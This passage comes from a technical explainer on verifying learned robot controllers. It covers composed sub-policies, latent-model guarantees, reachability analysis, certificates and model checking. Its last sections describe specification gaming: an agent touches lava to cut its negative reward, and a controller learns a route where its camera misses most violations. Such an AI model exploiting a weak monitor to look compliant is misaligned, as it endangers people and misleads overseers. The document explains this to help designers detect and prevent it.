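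1. It finds the lowest set of targets p_c that would let some plan meet the specification.
2. It trains the sub-policy furthest below its target.
3. It estimates that sub-policy's success rate from test runs and updates the model.
4. If a sub-policy has used up its training budget, it treats the latest estimate as the most that sub-policy can achieve.

The loop stops when the predicted success probability is high enough or when no set of achievable targets would meet the specification. In the second case, the designer can accept a lower success probability, allow more training or divide the task differently.

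Neary and colleagues tested this in a labyrinth where an agent had to reach the goal with probability 0.95 and touching lava ended the attempt in failure. There were 12 possible sub-policies, each for crossing part of the labyrinth. The grid version had 1,600 states, and each action had a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different action.

The algorithm first chose the shortest route, which used four sub-policies and passed through the lava rooms. One of these sub-policies needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 before its training budget ran out. The algorithm then switched to a longer route that avoided the lava and used five sub-policies, each with a target of 0.99, as in the delivery calculation. All five reached their targets, and the predicted success probability for the whole route rose above 0.95. The predictions closely matched the success rates the researchers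 measured when they ran the complete system.

The difficult sub-policy did better with image observations, reaching 0.94. The model predicted an overall success probability of 0.91, so the algorithm again switched to the longer route. In a third version, the agent rolled a ball through a physics simulation. Its sub-policies received a negative reward for their distance from the exit. The agent could limit this negative reward by touching lava to end its attempt early, so the researchers had to add a penalty for touching lava.

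In the grid version, this method met the specification in under 2 million training steps, compared with about 30 million for one policy trained on the whole task. In the ball version, it took 450,000 steps, while the single policy still failed after more than 13 million. As Neary and colleagues acknowledge, these comparisons aren't fair, because their method was given the start and end of each part of the task. The totals for the grid version also leave out the runs used to estimate success rates.

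The researchers then built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. Training for the first took 150,000 steps. For the fourth, every sub-policy the plan needed already existed, so the algorithm could predict that the system would meet its specification without running it in that labyrinth.

#### From estimated rates to a guarantee

The theorem requires the lowest success rate from any entry state, but the researchers estimated an average by running each grid sub-policy 300 times from randomly chosen entry states. Suppose a sub-policy always succeeds from nine of its ten entry states but only 90% of the time from the tenth. Its average success rate is 99%, but if the previous sub-policy always ends in that tenth state, its actual rate is 90%. Five such sub-policies in sequence would then succeed only 59% of the time, instead of the 95% calculated from the average.

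The estimates are also uncertain. If a sub-policy fails three times in 300 runs, its observed success rate is 0.99, but the 95% lower limit is about 0.974. Multiplying five such limits gives 0.88. Neary and colleagues describe their estimates as rough but good enough for planning, and the experiments support this. A safety case would need more runs, especially from the entry states where the sub-policy does worst.

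Testing sub-policies separately can take more runs than testing the whole delivery. To show with 95% confidence that all five sub-policies succeed at least 99% of the time, a tester can require 99% confidence for each, which takes 459 clean runs per sub-policy and 2,295 in total. Showing with the same confidence that the whole delivery succeeds at least 95% of the time takes only 59 clean runs. But the designer can reuse the results of separate tests for any new route made from the same sub-policies, and can see which sub-policy needs more work.

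### Planning over learned models of rooms

In the labyrinth, each sub-policy has one success probability, regardless of how the agent entered the room. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) also models the inside of the rooms. The designer supplies a map showing which rooms connect, and the system learns a policy for leaving a room in each direction while avoiding dangers such as moving adversaries.

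A neural network assigns each situation, such as a camera image, to one of a finite number of simplified states. The system learns a model of these states, called a latent model, at the same time as the policy, which chooses actions using only the simplified states. Because the latent model is finite, a program can calculate how likely an agent following the policy is to leave the room safely in the intended direction.

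The planner combines these results on the map. Its best choice can depend on where the agent came from. For example, the policy for leaving to the right might be safe if the agent entered through one door but lead into danger if it entered through another. Delgrange and colleagues prove that it's enough for the planner to keep track of the last door, so its model grows with the number of connections on the map, not the number of situations inside the rooms. For 49 rooms in a 7 × 7 square, the model needs 168 states for the possible ways to enter a room, plus one for failure.

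The calculation uses discounting, so a run that reaches the goal after k steps has a value of γᵏ and an unsuccessful run has a value of 0. This lets the planner multiply the values of successive rooms, but the product is lower than the actual probability of success.

#### What the probabilistic guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the difference between the value in the latent model and the value in the real environment. It depends on the transition loss L, which measures how badly the latent model predicts the next simplified state. L is 0 if the predicted probabilities are always correct and can be as high as 1. Averaged over the states the agent visits, the difference in value is at most

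γL / (1 − γ)

A simulator can give a probably approximately correct (PAC) estimate of L, meaning that, with a stated confidence, the true loss exceeds the estimate by at most a small margin. A margin of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 sampled steps.

The guarantee is valid, but the losses in the experiments were too large for it to be useful. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 in a grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in ViZDoom, an environment based on the video game Doom. At γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the loss by 99, so even the smallest of these losses gives a bound of about 32 on the difference between values that lie between 0 and 1. With a margin of 0.01, a latent model with an estimated loss of zero would still have a bound of 0.99. To limit the average difference to 0.05, the loss would have to be about 0.0005.

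Designers usually want to know the value at the start of a run. The bound for that value is larger still, because it is L/(1 − γ) multiplied by the average episode length.

#### Different starting states after training

Combining the rooms can also make the average loss from training misleading. During training, an agent might start anywhere in a room, but under the planner it always enters through a door. Suppose the latent model is accurate everywhere except near one door, where its loss is 0.5. If the agent spends 1% of its training time near that door, the average loss is 0.005, but it rises to 0.10 if the agent spends 20% of its time there in the finished system.

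Delgrange and colleagues prove that the room guarantees can still extend to the whole system if training covers every state the agent will later visit. The bound includes an extra term for errors in the learned model of where the agent enters each room, and it multiplies the room losses by a constant to allow for differences like the one in this example. Reducing the losses in separate rooms therefore eventually makes the whole prediction accurate, but a designer would need the constant's value to calculate a usable bound.

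#### Predicted and observed values

The experiments test the predictions directly. In the table, the success rate is the share of runs that reached the goal. The two values are both discounted at 0.99, so they should be nearly equal if the model is accurate. A life is one hit that the agent can take.

| Environment | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
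| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| ViZDoom, 8 adversaries | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| ViZDoom, 14 adversaries | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| ViZDoom, 20 adversaries | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions were good in ViZDoom and poor in the grid world. With nine rooms and three lives, the predicted value was 43 times the observed one. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid world predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the observed value and the success rate. But in this case that range is 0.010 to 0.70, so almost any prediction would fall inside it.

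The gap may come from how long the runs took. A success rate of 70% and a value of 0.010 imply that successful runs averaged at least 420 steps. If the success rate in the latent model were the same, a value of 0.434 would correspond to successes after about 48 steps. The 0.010 could also be a misprint, since the same nine rooms with one life give a much higher value. However, the other grid worlds with several lives also show gaps of 20 times or more. All the grid predictions were too high, so a safety check that relied on them could pass a controller that should fail.

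The system reused four policies, one for each direction, without retraining them for larger grids or more adversaries. The estimated losses came from the original environments, so they don't directly cover the altered ones. Reuse worked fairly well in the 25-room grids but almost never succeeded in the 49-room ones.

Even so, dividing the task made it possible to learn. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the value of each action, couldn't find a way to the goal of the whole grid even with reward shaping. In the later experiments, the same kind of learner, with standard improvements and shaping, still struggled with nine rooms and 11 adversaries. The room policies learned their shorter tasks, but they also had a map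 and a separate goal for each room, so the comparison doesn't show that shaping is ineffective in general.

### Proofs about neural controllers

Testing can miss a starting state from which the controller fails. Formal verification checks every state in a chosen set, using a mathematical description of the controller and its environment.

#### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that is certain to contain every state the system could reach next. It repeats this calculation for each step of a chosen period. If none of the sets contains a state that violates a constraint, the system is safe for the whole period.

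The difficulty is that the calculated sets can grow much faster than the real ones. Suppose a robot is 4 to 5 metres from an occupied aisle, and once a second its network sets its speed to half the remaining distance per second. The robot halves its distance each second and never enters the aisle. A simple analysis might store distance and speed as two separate ranges and forget that one depends on the other:

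| Time | True distance (m) | Calculated distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| 1 second | 2 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 seconds | 1 to 1.25 | 0 to 2.25 |
| 3 seconds | 0.5 to 0.625 | −1.125 to 2.25 |

After three seconds, the analysis can't rule out that the robot has entered the aisle. A more precise analysis would track the relationship between distance and speed, but this takes more computation. Many networks use units that are either off or pass their input on unchanged, and an exact analysis may have to consider both cases for each unit. The sub-policies in the grid labyrinth had two hidden layers of 64 units each. A network of that size built from such units would have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸, although a good analysis can rule out most of them.

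Hierarchy makes these proofs shorter. A designer can analyse each sub-policy from all its entry states and check that every state it could end in meets the next sub-policy's entry conditions. Errors in the calculation then don't carry over from one sub-policy to the next. If the calculated set of end states is too large to fit within those conditions, the proof fails even if the real system is safe.

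#### Learned certificates

Instead of following the system step by step, a designer can look for a certificate, a function B that assigns a danger score to every state. For a limit of 2% on the chance of a violation, B has to satisfy four conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is at most 0.02 in every starting state.
- It is at least 1 in every state that counts as a violation.
- From every other state, its average value after the next step is no higher than its current value.

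If more than 2% of runs reached a violation, the average score would rise above 0.02, which the last condition rules out. The 2% limit therefore holds for runs of any length. A neural network can learn B from sampled states, but a separate program must check that the conditions hold everywhere, including between the samples.

That check takes far more computation as the number of variables grows. The rolling ball in the labyrinth has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. Dividing each into 100 intervals gives 100 million cells. Adding one moving person, with another four variables, gives 10¹⁶ cells. The checker can use larger cells where B is far from breaking a condition. But a camera image has thousands of variables, so this approach can't work directly on pixels.

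Certificates also work for hierarchies, since a designer can find one for each sub-policy and combine their probabilities. Delgrange and colleagues point out that an earlier method of this kind requires a model of the environment in advance, while theirs requires only a simulator. The earlier method's certificate gives a definite limit for the known model, whereas the simulator-based guarantee also depends on how accurately the learned model matches the simulator.

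#### Probabilistic model checking

When a model has a finite number of states, a program can calculate the probability of a violation by solving equations. Suppose the delivery robot waits outside an occupied aisle. At each step, there is a 20% chance that the aisle clears and the robot passes safely, a 1% chance that it wrongly judges the aisle empty and enters, and a 79% chance that it keeps waiting. If v is the probability of an eventual violation, then

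v = 0.01 + 0.79v

which gives v ≈ 4.8%. A 1% risk per step therefore breaks a 2% limit for the run. Model checkers solve the same kind of equation for many states at once, and can also choose the actions that give the lowest probability.

The number of states limits this method. The nine-room grid has 3,600 cells, so the positions of the agent and 11 adversaries alone allow up to 3,600¹², or about 5 × 10⁴², combinations. In 2025, Delgrange and colleagues avoided this problem by checking a small model for each room and then a model of the map, which let them plan for 49 rooms. Their results also show that these smaller models can introduce error, because an exact calculation on an inaccurate latent model gives an inaccurate prediction.

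### Errors that tests and proofs can both miss

Both approaches check the controller against a written specification, so neither can detect mistakes in the specification itself. The delivery formula, for example, lets the robot stay in an aisle when someone walks in. Even if the robot completes 299 runs without a recorded violation, or a proof covering every state shows that it satisfies the formula, it could still injure people. To find such mistakes, the designer can ask people who know the building to watch a sample of successful runs and report anything unacceptable.

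Verification can also fail because the model is wrong. If five sub-policies each succeed 99% of the time in simulation but only 97% in the real building, where people walk faster, the failure rate for the whole delivery rises from about 5% to 14%. A proof based on the simulator would still be mathematically correct, but its conclusion wouldn't apply to the building. A shorter test there could reveal the difference.

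Some modelling assumptions are easy to overlook. Neary and colleagues assume that a mechanism correctly detects when a sub-policy has reached its exit. If the mechanism triggers too early, the next sub-policy starts outside its entry conditions and the theorem no longer applies. Delgrange and colleagues assume that the simplified states keep safe and dangerous situations separate. If the network maps an empty doorway and an occupied one to the same simplified state, the latent model can't represent the danger correctly.

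#### A detector used for both training and testing

The hardest error to notice comes from using one violation detector for everything. Suppose the delivery robot has a second short route through a dimly lit aisle. Like SHORT, it returns 9 before any penalty, but it enters an occupied aisle on 8% of runs. The robot's camera detects only one in 20 of these violations, so the recorded rate is 0.4%. With a penalty of 100 in the first version of the example, the average returns are:

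| Route | True violation rate | Recorded violation rate | Average return in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHORT | 5% | 5% | 4 |
| Dim route | 8% | 0.4% | 8.6 |
| DETOUR | 0% | 0% | 7 |

The controller learns to take the dim route because the camera misses most violations there. If the tester uses the same camera, the controller appears to meet a 2% limit easily, although it breaks the rule on 8% of runs. More testing with that camera would only give a more precise estimate of the rate of detected violations. A constraint with a multiplier would fail in the same way, and a shield that relies on the same camera would let the robot into the aisle.

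Raising the penalty above 500 would make DETOUR the best choice here, but only because the camera catches some violations. If it caught none, no penalty would be large enough, just as no red-light penalty could stop the simulated cars from driving around the stop line.

The test should therefore use a detector that played no part in training, such as ceiling cameras or people reviewing recordings. Reviewers should include runs in which the robot's camera detected no violation. On the dim route, about 7.6% of those runs contain a missed violation, so a random sample of 38 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the designer then trains the controller on the reviewers' findings, it may learn to avoid whatever they tend to notice, and the next test will need a different check.
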